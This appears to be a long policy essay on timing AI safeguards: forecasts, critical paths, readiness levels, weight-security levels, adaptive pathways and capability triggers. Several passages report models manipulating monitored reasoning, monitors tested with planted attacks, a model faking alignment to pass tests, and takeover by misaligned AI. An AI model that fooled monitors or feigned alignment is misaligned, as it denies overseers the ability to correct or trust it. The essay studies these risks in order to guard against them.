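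Hobbhahn's date is the most useful of the three because, even if the forecast is wrong, a company can ask at any time whether it could meet his two conditions within a couple of years. Neither condition looks assured now. Anthropic's main security improvements aren't due until July, and Pachocki says OpenAI's newer models are better at manipulating the written reasoning that the company monitors. Companies have at least published more of their plans since 2025.

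### Whether to plan from arrival dates at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, think arrival dates are the wrong basis for policy. In "AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025), they compare AI to electricity. Factory owners took decades to benefit much from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society at a similar pace, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, the danger has no single arrival date from which planners could subtract a lead time. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of harm, and they warn that restricting AI to a few tightly controlled projects would make society more fragile.

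METR's findings on judgement support part of this view, and Newsroom America reports that Kapoor wasn't surprised by them. But the comparison with factories is weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as they train it. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI is already speeding up research substantially at the kind of company best able to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that even self-improving AI has to learn from experience in the outside world, which takes time. METR's estimate doesn't settle that question because it covers how fast models improve, not what people do with them.

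People who plan from early dates also reply that preparing too late does more harm than preparing too early, an argument that doesn't depend on their date being right. A government that prepares for automated research in 2027 and gets it in 2035 has wasted some money, but one that prepares for 2035 and gets it in 2027 may not be able to correct the mistake.

The reply is correct if being late is worse than being early, and that difference can be expressed as a number. Suppose each month late is k times as bad as each month early. The plan with the lowest expected loss then has a 1/(k + 1) chance of being late. If k is 1, that chance is 50 per cent, so a planner should aim for the median date. If k is 9, the chance is 10 per cent, and the planner should aim for a much earlier date, closer to Anthropic's "as soon as" date than to Kokotajlo's median.

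The value of k depends on the safeguard. It is probably large for verification research, because the research is fairly cheap and the US could use the results for export enforcement even if superintelligence never came. But MIRI's halt would stop all frontier training, so every month it came too early would delay whatever benefits better models could bring. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that tight restrictions make society more fragile, an early halt would also do harm. Someone who believed that and doubted the danger could reasonably put k below 1, which would mean planning for a date later than the median.

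Treating extinction as infinitely bad doesn't solve this. As k grows without limit, the acceptable chance of being late falls to zero, and every safeguard that might help becomes due immediately. A government with limited money and staff still wouldn't know which safeguards to put in place first.

Early dates can also damage forecasters' credibility. If 2027 ends without superhuman AI researchers, officials who took political risks to prepare for them may be less willing to listen to the next forecast, which could be right. Planners can reduce this risk by giving a range of dates and starting with work that would be useful even if the forecast is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour such work, especially research that reduces uncertainty about AI. The dispute over arrival dates therefore matters little for chip tracking or verification research, but it matters a great deal for a halt,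 where the two sides also have to settle how much harm halting early would do.

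## Ordering the steps with critical paths, stage gates and readiness levels

A latest start date shows how long planners can put off a single step. Most plans have many steps, some running side by side, and a government that can't speed up all of them needs to know which ones determine the finish date. Engineers use the critical-path method to find those steps. They use stage gates to decide whether work may continue, and readiness levels to describe how close a technology is to working in real use. These tools suit data centres and monitoring devices well, but alignment research much less.

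### Finding the longest chain

Engineers at DuPont and Remington Rand developed the critical-path method in the late 1950s. A planner lists every step, estimates how long it will take, and notes which steps have to wait for others. The longest chain of dependent steps is the critical path, and its length determines how soon the project can finish.

The following example and its durations are invented. Two countries want a verified limit on AI training. Engineers develop and install monitoring devices while diplomats negotiate an agreement and legislatures ratify it. When both branches of work are finished, the countries inspect the equipment together.

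| Step | Duration | Months, if talks start at once | Months, if talks wait for working devices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Develop devices | 18 months | 0–18 | 0–18 |
| Install devices | 9 months | 18–27 | 18–27 |
| Negotiate | 12 months | 0–12 | 18–30 |
| Ratify | 9 months | 12–21 | 30–39 |
| Joint inspection | 3 months | 27–30 | 39–42 |

If talks start at once, the project takes 30 months. The engineering branch needs 27 months and the diplomatic branch 21, so the diplomatic branch can slip by six months (its slack) without delaying the inspection. Faster ratification would not shorten the project, but each month saved in development would shorten it by a month, until the two branches were equally long.

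Now suppose the negotiators refuse to start until they have seen working devices, which is half of the deadlock between talks and verification technology. No step takes any longer, but the total rises to 42 months. Diplomacy is now on the critical path, and installation has 12 months of slack, so hiring extra installation crews would not shorten the total.

A weaker dependency adds much less time. If the negotiators need to see only a laboratory prototype, and engineers can show them one by month six, ratification and installation both end in month 27 and the project again takes 30 months in total. Each month the prototype slips past month six adds a month to the project, so the prototype should get money and staff before the installation does.

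The method gives a single finish date, which can make a plan look safer than it is. Suppose a third branch, training the inspectors, also has to finish before the joint inspection, and each branch has an independent 80 per cent chance of being on time. The chance that all three finish on time is only 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Raising that to 80 per cent would require about a 93 per cent chance for each branch.

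### What a gate needs

A stage gate is a checkpoint at which work may continue only if it meets stated conditions. The joint inspection in the example is one. To be effective, a gate needs a measurable condition, a judge independent of those who want to continue, and real power to stop the work.

A framework for evaluating AI systems, *R-BED* (2026), shows how exact the condition can be. It grades safeguards on four levels, each of which includes the ones before it:

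- **Present:** the safeguard exists and someone has recorded it.
- **Designed:** reviewers have confirmed that it operates outside the model's judgement, that the model has no way around it, and that it fails safely.
- **Observed:** its measured performance meets thresholds that people fixed in advance.
- **Verified:** an independent party has checked the evidence.

If a team measures its own safeguard, the safeguard can reach "observed" at most. A safeguard that misses its threshold stays at "designed", however much testing it has had. Under *R-BED*, safeguards against the most serious failures must reach at least "observed", and normally "verified".

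The thresholds apply to the cautious end of the confidence interval. Suppose a monitor may miss no more than 1 per cent of attacks. If it catches all 100 planted attacks in a test, its true miss rate could still be almost 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, so it fails. To pass, it would need to catch about 300 without a miss. This condition is much harder to dispute than "the monitor works well". By contrast, Anthropic found its own capability thresholds too ambiguous to be sure whether a model had crossed them.

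Independent review is harder to arrange than measurement. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) proposed a series of reviews in which the panel changes as a project matures. At the start, the head of the research team is the only reviewer. Engineers join later, and before deployment a panel representing everyone with a stake in the project makes a go or no-go decision. This is a good way to catch ordinary faults, since product engineers notice things that researchers overlook. But everyone with a stake may want the project to go ahead, and the reviews don't require a reviewer who has nothing to gain from it.

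The power to stop a project at a gate depends partly on the schedule. The example allows three months for the joint inspection but no time to redo work if the inspection fails. If inspectors find a fault that requires repeating the nine-month installation and the inspection, the project takes 42 months instead of 30. A one-in-four chance of that raises the expected duration to 33 months. A government that has promised the limit for month 30 has assumed that the inspection will succeed, and inspectors who find a fault in month 29 will be under heavy pressure to call it minor.

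Lavin and colleagues plan for failure with "switchbacks", which are returns to an earlier stage. Any change to a component already in use sends it back at least to the stage where engineers integrate it with other systems. AI companies replace their main models every few months, so this rule would require them to repeat much of their safety testing just as often.

### From NASA's scale to AI

NASA introduced technology readiness levels to describe how mature a technology is. On the nine-level scale in GAO's *Appendix VIII*, level 1 is preliminary research on a basic concept, and laboratory demonstrations come at around level 4. A technology reaches level 9 when it is part of a product that has worked in its intended environment. The levels don't measure how long the next step will take, but planners can use them to identify lead times to distrust, such as an estimate for a level 2 device,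 which nobody has built yet.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* applies a version of the readiness scale to 20 ways of monitoring or restricting AI chips. Cloud providers' billing records and rough measurements of a site's power use are ready now, at levels 7 to 9. On-chip meters that count operations are at level 2 or 3, with no working prototype. The mechanisms that treaties need most are generally the least mature.

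The same paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop these meters, and another four years to get them into enough chips. If the companies started in January 2027, the meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Installation took only nine months in the earlier example because crews were adding devices to existing data centres. Meters inside chips spread only as operators buy new chips, which could take longer than developing the meters.

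Lavin and colleagues adapted NASA's scale to machine learning, adding a level 0 for purely theoretical work. Their most useful rule for planners is that a system is only as ready as its least mature part. A treaty's verification system isn't ready if the two countries have no way to certify its network taps, even if the taps work perfectly in a pilot.

The original scale also misses some ways AI fails. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that an AI could reach level 7, a prototype in its operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. A target-recognition system might work in clear weather but not in fog. For military AI, they propose five gates: alignment, justified confidence, governance, data readiness and human readiness. A system must meet a minimum standard in each, so excellent test results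 can't make up for operators who don't know when to distrust it. *RAIL* (2026) describes case studies of a similar scale in which commercially mature systems, at NASA's level 9, scored as low as level 1.

### RAND's security levels

The clearest readiness scale for AI safety work covers only the protection of model weights from theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop.

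| Level | Attackers it should stop |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The speaker in *Security*, a 2025 talk published by FAR.AI, estimated that most leading AI companies were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4.

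SL5 includes every measure from the lower levels and adds much stricter ones. A company has to store the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, supervise everyone who goes near them, and routinely inspect devices. It has to make its own hardware and software or buy them from extremely reliable suppliers. It needs eight independent layers of security, twice as many as SL4. It also has to put security ahead of keeping the service running, so engineers couldn't plug in an outside laptop even to fix an urgent fault.

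RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". Companies normally serve their models over the internet, and RAND thought nobody could use standard products and methods to defend a connected system against a determined, capable state. More research was needed before companies could meet SL5 while serving customers, and they would probably need help from national security agencies. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state operations.

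RAND normally recommends that a company finish one level before starting the next. But it advised companies that need to climb several levels within a few years to start the slowest measures early, in parallel with the easier ones. A critical-path calculation would lead to the same conclusion.

### The slowest parts of SL5

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) followed this approach in the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which deals almost entirely with long-lead items. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They have in mind an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

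Buildings are slow to secure. Rooms that hold protected systems need unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against stray radio signals and, where possible, no windows, and builders should put much of this in during construction. Chips take even longer to change, because their security features take years to develop and a customer has to influence the design early. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, still rely on a separate processor to isolate their memory, and commercial security designs generally don't cover physical attacks. Staff also need deep vetting, and Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that private companies can do it well enough without government help.

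Like Plan A, the draft calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave where the weights are stored. At an illustrative 10 kilobytes per second, copying a terabyte of weights would take just over three years, even if every other defence had failed. The limit also makes it hard to train one model across several sites, so the draft suggests staff might have to carry encrypted drives between them.

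The task force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Those six months cover only the switch, so the buildings, chips and vetted staff must already be in place. If OpenAI's automated researcher arrived on target in March 2028, a company that wanted SL5 by then would have to decide by September 2027, before the task force expects SL5 to be possible. Under the AI Futures Project's November forecast, which puts superhuman AI researchers in 2027, the company would have to decide even earlier.

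### What has been built since 2024

RAND's own view has changed the most. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents an SL5 design for sites that only run trained models, and says companies could build them with proven technology. These sites would have limited connections, fixed software and few visitors. They would suit governments that want to use a finished model for national security work, but a company whose researchers and AI agents constantly rewrite code couldn't work there.

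Thiergart and colleagues try to allow such research by dividing the isolated network. Only tested and signed code may run in the enclaves that hold the weights, while AI-written experiments run in confined environments elsewhere on the network. This is a sensible compromise, though nobody knows yet how much it would slow researchers down.

RAND's phrase "proven technologies" describes the parts of an SL5 site. By Lavin and colleagues' rule, the whole site is less ready than those parts suggest, and RAND calls for detailed design and prototyping. The task force has begun this work and is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with leading AI companies, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a recruitment page for the MATS research training programme.

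Official work is at an earlier stage. In July 2025, America's AI Action Plan called for standards for high-security data centres. A year later, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a first draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which analyses threats and lays the groundwork for later guidelines. The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, supply chains and staff, which include some of the slowest parts of SL5, to a related project. The agenda for NIST's July workshop included a talk on the task force's SL5 draft, so NIST knows of that work (NIST, 2026).

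The delay matters because companies are building data centres quickly. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the US think tank IAPS, notes that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and that some can't be added later. If a site opens before there is a standard, its owner may not be able to bring it up to SL5.

IFP has proposed that the US government pay for the rest of the sequence. The government would start with a feasibility study, then build small pilot sites that run models but don't do their main training, and only then build full-scale SL5 facilities costing tens of billions of dollars. This order is right because a design fault would cost far less to fix in a pilot. IFP also wants hardware research to reach at least level 5 on NASA's scale, to help move it from the laboratory to commercial products.

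Even a perfect SL5 site would protect only what is inside it. RAND has extended its five security levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. It considers these insights far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

### Why alignment research doesn't fit

A company planning an SL5 site can list the buildings, chips and staff it needs, even if it is unsure how long each will take. Most of these items could be scheduled with a technique the US Navy introduced in 1958 for projects with uncertain durations. The technique wouldn't work for reliable detection of malicious content in outside data, which Thiergart and colleagues want but admit may require research breakthroughs. Until then, they would keep the data in a separate staging area for screening.

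For alignment, planners can't yet list most of the steps. They can draw one box labelled "align superintelligence", but any duration they write in it is a guess. If that guess is measured in decades, alignment will be on the critical path however long the other steps take, and the calculation will just return the guess. The critical path method still works for supporting steps, such as building secure sites or giving outside evaluators access to a company's systems.

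A safety technique for superintelligence can't yet reach readiness level 9, because that level requires it to work in its intended environment, which doesn't exist yet. Its first real trial would be the event it was supposed to make safe. Success in other environments may not carry over. Rating-based training, for example, would probably score level 9 for today's chatbots, but OpenAI didn't expect it to work for superintelligence.

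A failure may also stay hidden. The monitor that caught 300 planted attacks probably misses fewer than 1 per cent of real ones, but only if real attacks resemble the planted ones. A model that only pretended to be aligned could pass any number of such tests.

Security has a milder version of this problem. IAPS notes that Chinese state hackers have stayed in critical American networks for months or years before anyone noticed. But security engineers know that the failure to prevent is theft of the model's weights, and a slow outbound connection limits how fast an intruder can copy them, even if the intruder is never detected. Researchers can confine a model in a similar way, but they have no equivalent limit on its goals.

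There is also no accepted test of when alignment is finished. Browne and Bailey suggest that a system could pass their alignment gate if extensive testing finds no violation of certain rules, but they concede that complete assurance is "arguably impossible". Their standard is reasonable for the systems they discuss, which do narrow tasks under human supervision. It would be much weaker for an AI that can plan around its tests.

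A post on Anthropic's alignment blog about an approach called "Bumpers" acknowledges this difficulty. It assumes that existing techniques can probably align early general AI, at least under ideal conditions, but that researchers won't soon be able to predict reliably whether a particular attempt will succeed. If both assumptions are right, a company could align its model without being able to prove it. A strict gate might then block a safe model indefinitely, but loosening it might let a dangerous one through.

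Which mistake is worse depends largely on whether people can reverse it. Lavin and colleagues' switchbacks work because a team can withdraw a faulty product and try again. A company could take the same approach to small, reversible permissions, such as letting a model run experiments in a confined environment once monitors had caught an agreed share of planted attacks. Letting a model design its successor with little human checking is much harder to reverse, so it needs a far stricter gate. MIRI's halt and Plan A both depend on somebody eventually opening that gate, but neither plan includes a test for when to open it.

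## Plans that wait for triggers instead of dates

A trigger sets off a planned action, unlike a stage gate, which holds work back. Planners who can't forecast when a danger will arrive can decide in advance what they would do at each stage, then watch for signs that the stage has been reached. Water engineers have developed this approach furthest because they have to protect cities from a sea that is rising at an uncertain rate. The approach is harder to apply to AI because AI capabilities can double within months, so a trigger has to fire very early to leave time for a response.

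### How adaptive pathways work

In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) set out a ten-step method and tried it on the lower Rhine in the Netherlands. As in backcasting, the planner starts by defining success in measurable terms. For the Rhine, this meant no floods for 100 years and a water shortage about once in ten years. The planner then compares this objective with a range of possible futures, looks for the points where existing policy would fail, and lists actions that could help.

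Every action has a tipping point, a condition beyond which it no longer meets the objective. A dike of a given height, for example, fails once the water reaches a certain level. The year when conditions reach the tipping point is the action's "sell-by date", which depends on how fast conditions change. A rough range, such as 40 to 60 years from now, is good enough.

The planner next joins the actions into pathways, so that another action takes over when one is no longer enough. Haasnoot and colleagues draw the pathways like a metro map, with stations marking where the planner can switch actions. In their simplest example, current policy fails after four years and four other actions could replace it. Two would work for a century, one would work for only about five more years, and one would work for a century unless the climate changed in a particular way. A planner could choose the last option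 despite that risk and still switch to another action later.

Some choices rule out others. If the Dutch built large pumps to hold a lake at its present level, they couldn't also raise the lake to store more water. The planner therefore picks a few preferred routes and looks for cheap steps that keep them open, such as restricting what people build on land that a higher lake would flood.

The remaining steps are to carry out the first actions and set up monitoring. A signpost is a piece of information to track, and a trigger is the value at which a planned action starts. Most actions take time, so the trigger has to come well before the tipping point.

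The method depends heavily on how success is defined. Haasnoot and colleagues first estimated that existing Dutch policy would be sufficient for about 30 years. Newer modelling suggested that this estimate matched a much stricter standard, which allowed a shortage only once in 100 years. If a shortage were allowed once in ten years, the policy might last about 50 years in the same climate. Haasnoot and colleagues also observed that policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague, which makes it hard to tell when a policy has failed.

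### The Thames plan and its moving dates

The Thames Estuary 2100 Plan is probably the best-known working example. The Thames Barrier, which opened in the 1980s, closes to keep storm tides out of central London. London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) describes three thresholds that a rising sea will eventually cross:

- Storm tides go over the defences downstream of the Barrier.
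- The Barrier has to close for ordinary high tides as well as storms, so often that staff can't maintain it properly.
- A storm tide goes over the Barrier itself.

The second and third will probably come close together, and London will then need one of four solutions: an improved Thames Barrier, extra land to store floodwater, a new barrier further downstream, or a barrier with locks that could stay closed on many tides. The barrier with locks would be the best option if the sea rises quickly.

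Reeder and Ranger, in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?*, explain how the planners turned each threshold into a decision point. The planners estimated the water level at which an option would become necessary, then subtracted the time it would take to build. A latest start date is calculated the same way, but starting from a date instead of a water level. Under the original projections, the planners would choose between the large options around 2050. Until then, engineers would repair and raise existing defences, work that London would need under any option.

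This made the early steps unusually robust. While drawing up the plan, the team lowered its worst-case estimate of the rise by 2100 from 4.2 metres to 2.7 metres without changing its advice on near-term decisions. Later decisions have been less stable, as the 2023 update shows.

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise defences downstream | By 2040 | By 2040 |
| Time for planning that work | 5 years | 10–15 years |
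| Raise defences upstream | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Choose the Barrier's future | By 2050 | By 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | By 2070 | By 2070 |

According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the decision about the Barrier now comes earlier, to allow enough time for planning and approval. The chosen option is still due to be working by 2070, so the lead time has grown from 20 years to 30. Planning for the downstream defences also has to start earlier, by 2030 at the latest and possibly by 2025, instead of 2035. In both cases the planners had underestimated how much time people would need to do the work.

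The 2070 date may now be wrong too. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that London would need a new barrier 20 years earlier than planned, according to RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026). If that means 2050 and the work still takes 30 years, the government should have decided by 2020. An urgent project could probably get through planning and approval faster, but one of the most carefully monitored adaptive plans in the world may still have missed its most important decision point.

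There is also little evidence that the method leads to better decisions. Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues (2018) quote an earlier finding that researchers had done "very little work" to evaluate how useful adaptation pathways are to decision-makers.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky proposed a simpler kind of trigger for AI in "If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction", which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in September 2024. Under such a commitment, if a model reaches a specified dangerous capability, its developer must have specified protections in place or delay the model until they are ready. For example, a company whose model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction would need strong security against theft and reliable safeguards against misuse.

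The main attraction is that people don't have to agree on a forecast. Someone who expects such models next year and someone who never expects them can accept the same commitment, because the sceptic doesn't expect to pay for it. Anthropic's original scaling policy worked in this way, although its thresholds proved too ambiguous to apply as planned. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company.)

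### How early the trigger has to fire

The sceptic's bargain works only if the protections are ready or quick to build. If a response takes time L, and the measured capability doubles every D, the trigger has to be set at this fraction of the level at which the response must be in place:

trigger fraction = 2^(−L/D)

METR's latest estimate is that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If preparing a response takes 12 months, time horizons will double about 3.3 times in that period, growing about tenfold, so the trigger has to be set at about a tenth of the dangerous level.

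| Time the response takes | Trigger level if capability doubles every 3.6 months | Trigger level if it doubles every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 56% | 74% |
| 6 months | 31% | 55% |
| 12 months | 10% | 30% |
| 24 months | 1% | 9% |

IFP was still using a doubling time of roughly seven months in August 2026. A planner who needed 12 months to respond and relied on that figure would have set the trigger at 30 per cent. At the rate METR reported in November, that trigger would give only about six months' warning.

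Suppose a government wants verified limits on AI in place by the time models can do tasks that take a skilled person 2,000 hours, about a working year. That level is invented for illustration. On these assumptions, a response that takes 12 months would have to start when models reached about 200 hours. One that takes 24 months would have to start at about 20 hours, and public models have already passed that trigger by reaching 27.

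The Thames planners don't face this problem, because sea level rises by roughly similar amounts each decade. If extreme water levels rose steadily by 90 centimetres over a century, close to the plan's central estimate, 30 years' warning would mean acting when they were about 27 centimetres below the threshold, which is already visibly close.

With AI, the early trigger removes much of a sceptic's reason to agree to the plan. It is set at a tenth of the dangerous capability level, which a sceptic may well expect within a year even if they doubt the full level will ever be reached. They might still accept some minor preparations at that point, but are unlikely to accept a pause. A tenth of the time horizon also doesn't mean a tenth of the danger, since a model that can do 200-hour tasks might pose almost none of the risk in question.

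The lead time also has to include noticing that the trigger has fired and deciding what to do. If evaluators test models every three months, and officials then spend three months debating the results, a 12-month response can take 18 months in total. That is five doublings, so the trigger has to be set at one thirty-second of the dangerous level.

Measurement error can be even larger. Early this year, METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for one model's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, models would take about 13 months to get from the bottom of that range to the top, longer than the whole 12-month response.

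### Plans for different amounts of cooperation

The AI Futures Project distinguishes several plans by how much cooperation each requires. Plan A needs a deal between the US and China. Under Plan B, the US government takes the danger seriously without such a deal, and may sabotage Chinese projects to gain time. Plan C relies on one responsible company that leads its rivals by one to 12 months. Under Plan D, even that company's leaders aren't willing to slow down, and a small safety team does what it can.

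These look like the lines on Haasnoot and colleagues' map, except that a company following Plan C can't change to Plan A on its own, because the change depends on two governments. It can make the change more likely, for instance by using its AI to develop verification technology or to demonstrate the risks to officials.

A rough draft of a roadmap for Plan C uses capability thresholds to separate its phases.

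| Phase | When it starts | What the company does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparation | Already under way | Gets ready while AI is too weak to be a major danger |
| Mitigation | AI makes research labour about three times as fast | Guards against AIs with hidden aims, and uses AI for safety research |
| Pause | AI is capable enough to take over AI research and safety work, if people could trust it | Stops raising general capability and spends most of its lead on safety |
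| After the handoff | People judge that they can trust the AIs | Lets the AIs manage further development |

The company would pause earlier if it had a large lead, or if it couldn't safely contain AIs up to the level at which the pause normally starts. If Chinese developers were advancing mostly by stealing American models and methods, the company could slow to China's unaided pace and keep most of its lead.

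It is hard to tell when even the first threshold has been crossed. Labour is only one input to AI progress, along with computing power, so tripling the speed of labour could speed up overall progress by much less than threefold. METR estimated in October that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, which is not enough to tell whether Anthropic has entered the second phase.

The larger weakness is that the pause starts at a capability threshold but has to end before the nearest competitor catches up. A company with a three-month lead can pause for less than three months, even if its safety research is going badly. The roadmap does not expect Plan C to make AI very safe, and describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the plan's most likely outcome. It also expects real companies to behave less sensibly than the plan assumes and to pass the thresholds without stopping.

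### Preparing before the trigger

IFP wrote its August 2026 report in response to a letter from more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies. In July they had asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. IFP found good evidence that companies were automating more of their research, but much less about how far this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. It therefore looked for policies that would be worth having anyway, using five criteria:

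1. They target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. They slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible.
3. They cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely.
4. They don't systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. They don't create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

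The 23 recommendations fall into seven areas.

| Area | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | 2 | Require companies to report safety incidents |
| Government capacity | 3 | Give CAISI at least $84 million a year |
| Risk management | 1 | Write guidelines, including thresholds, for rapid progress |
| Verification | 6 | Set up the verification consortium |
| Resilience | 2 | Invest in defences against cyberattacks and pandemics |
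| Extending the US lead | 7 | Tighten controls on chipmaking equipment |
| International cooperation | 2 | Draft risk guidelines with China |

The trigger in the guidelines is a risk threshold for automated research. If it were crossed, the government and companies would consider moving staff and computing power from that research to serving customers, safety research, or making society more resilient. IFP leaves CAISI to work out the threshold with companies and outside evaluators, and doesn't argue that automation already justifies such a shift. It thinks the guidelines would be valuable mainly because government and industry would have to plan together for a sudden jump in capability.

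Preparation of this kind allows a higher trigger level. If it cuts a 12-month response to three months, the trigger can rise from 10 per cent of the dangerous level to 56 per cent. People would then have much better evidence that the danger was real before they had to do anything expensive, and sceptics would have less reason to object.

The 23 recommendations are not all equally safe bets, though. The largest group would extend the American lead, partly by making it easier to build data centres and supply them with electricity. These steps are useful if AI turns out to be manageable, but if governments later wanted a halt, they would have more sites to inspect or switch off.

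The plan for gathering information is also weaker than it should be. IFP wants companies to publish signposts such as how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI, how often people review the work, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. The law requires almost none of this, and IFP recommends leaving it voluntary. A company nearing a threshold could stop publishing the figures that would reveal this. IFP also wants CAISI to place staff inside the companies, which would help if those staff could see the same figures.

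### Disputed and ignored triggers

Planners can reduce ambiguity by naming the test, the tester and the critical value in advance, but they still have to choose something measurable. Haasnoot and colleagues point out that peak river flows vary so much from year to year that a change in the climate is hard to detect in them, whereas sea level and land use change gradually and are easier to track. For AI, computing power and spending are likewise steadier signposts than capability tests, but they are weaker measures of danger.

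Even a clear measurement can lead to a dispute, because the response places a burden on someone. Under a treaty, the US and China would each have a reason to question measurements of their own models. One remedy is to make the response automatic unless the parties agree to stop it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a rule like this, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Iran's allies on the council could not veto their return, and the sanctions came back in September 2025. Under MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, either the US or China can block a challenge inspection. A false alarm can also set off an automatic response, so automatic responses are best suited to small, reversible measures.

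A trigger can also fire without anyone acting on it. The Environment Agency owns only 12 per cent of the flood defences along the Thames estuary, according to its press release, so the plan also depends on action by many other landowners. More than ten years after the first plan, these partners were still asking the agency to clarify who was responsible for what. An AI plan that depends on several companies and two governments will need to settle responsibilities before its trigger fires.

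Sometimes an event makes people more willing to act than any measurement could. Haasnoot and colleagues expect public support for expensive water projects to rise after a dry year, and want plans to be ready by then. A serious AI incident could have the same effect. IFP fears that without a prepared plan, politicians under pressure would choose something crude, such as a ban on new data centres.

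### Which steps need a date

The Thames plan combines triggers with a calendar. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* describes reviews every five years and a full update every ten, which can bring planned work forward or postpone it. A similar system for AI would need much more frequent reviews. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would grow about 100,000-fold in five years, and by nearly 80 per cent in three months.

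| Step | What should start it | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification research and secure buildings | A date, as early as possible | They are slow and useful even if the danger comes late |
| Reviews of the evidence | Fixed dates, at least every three months | Officials can't skip a review because nothing seems wrong |
| Laws that would allow a pause | A date | Legislatures may be too slow after a trigger fires |
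| A costly limit on training | A trigger, with a fixed date for a decision if it hasn't fired | Acting too early is expensive, but the measurements could be wrong |
| The end of a halt | A condition | A date could arrive before the safety research is finished |

The fixed date in the fourth row would make officials reconsider the limit even if the tests had missed something. The European Commission's first proposal for delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties also combined a trigger with a final date, but lawmakers kept only the date. A limit on dangerous training needs a trigger as well, because the danger could arrive before the date.

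A company cannot carry out the last row alone, because its rivals will catch up whether or not its research is finished. The length of a halt can depend on the state of the research only if an agreement binds those rivals too.
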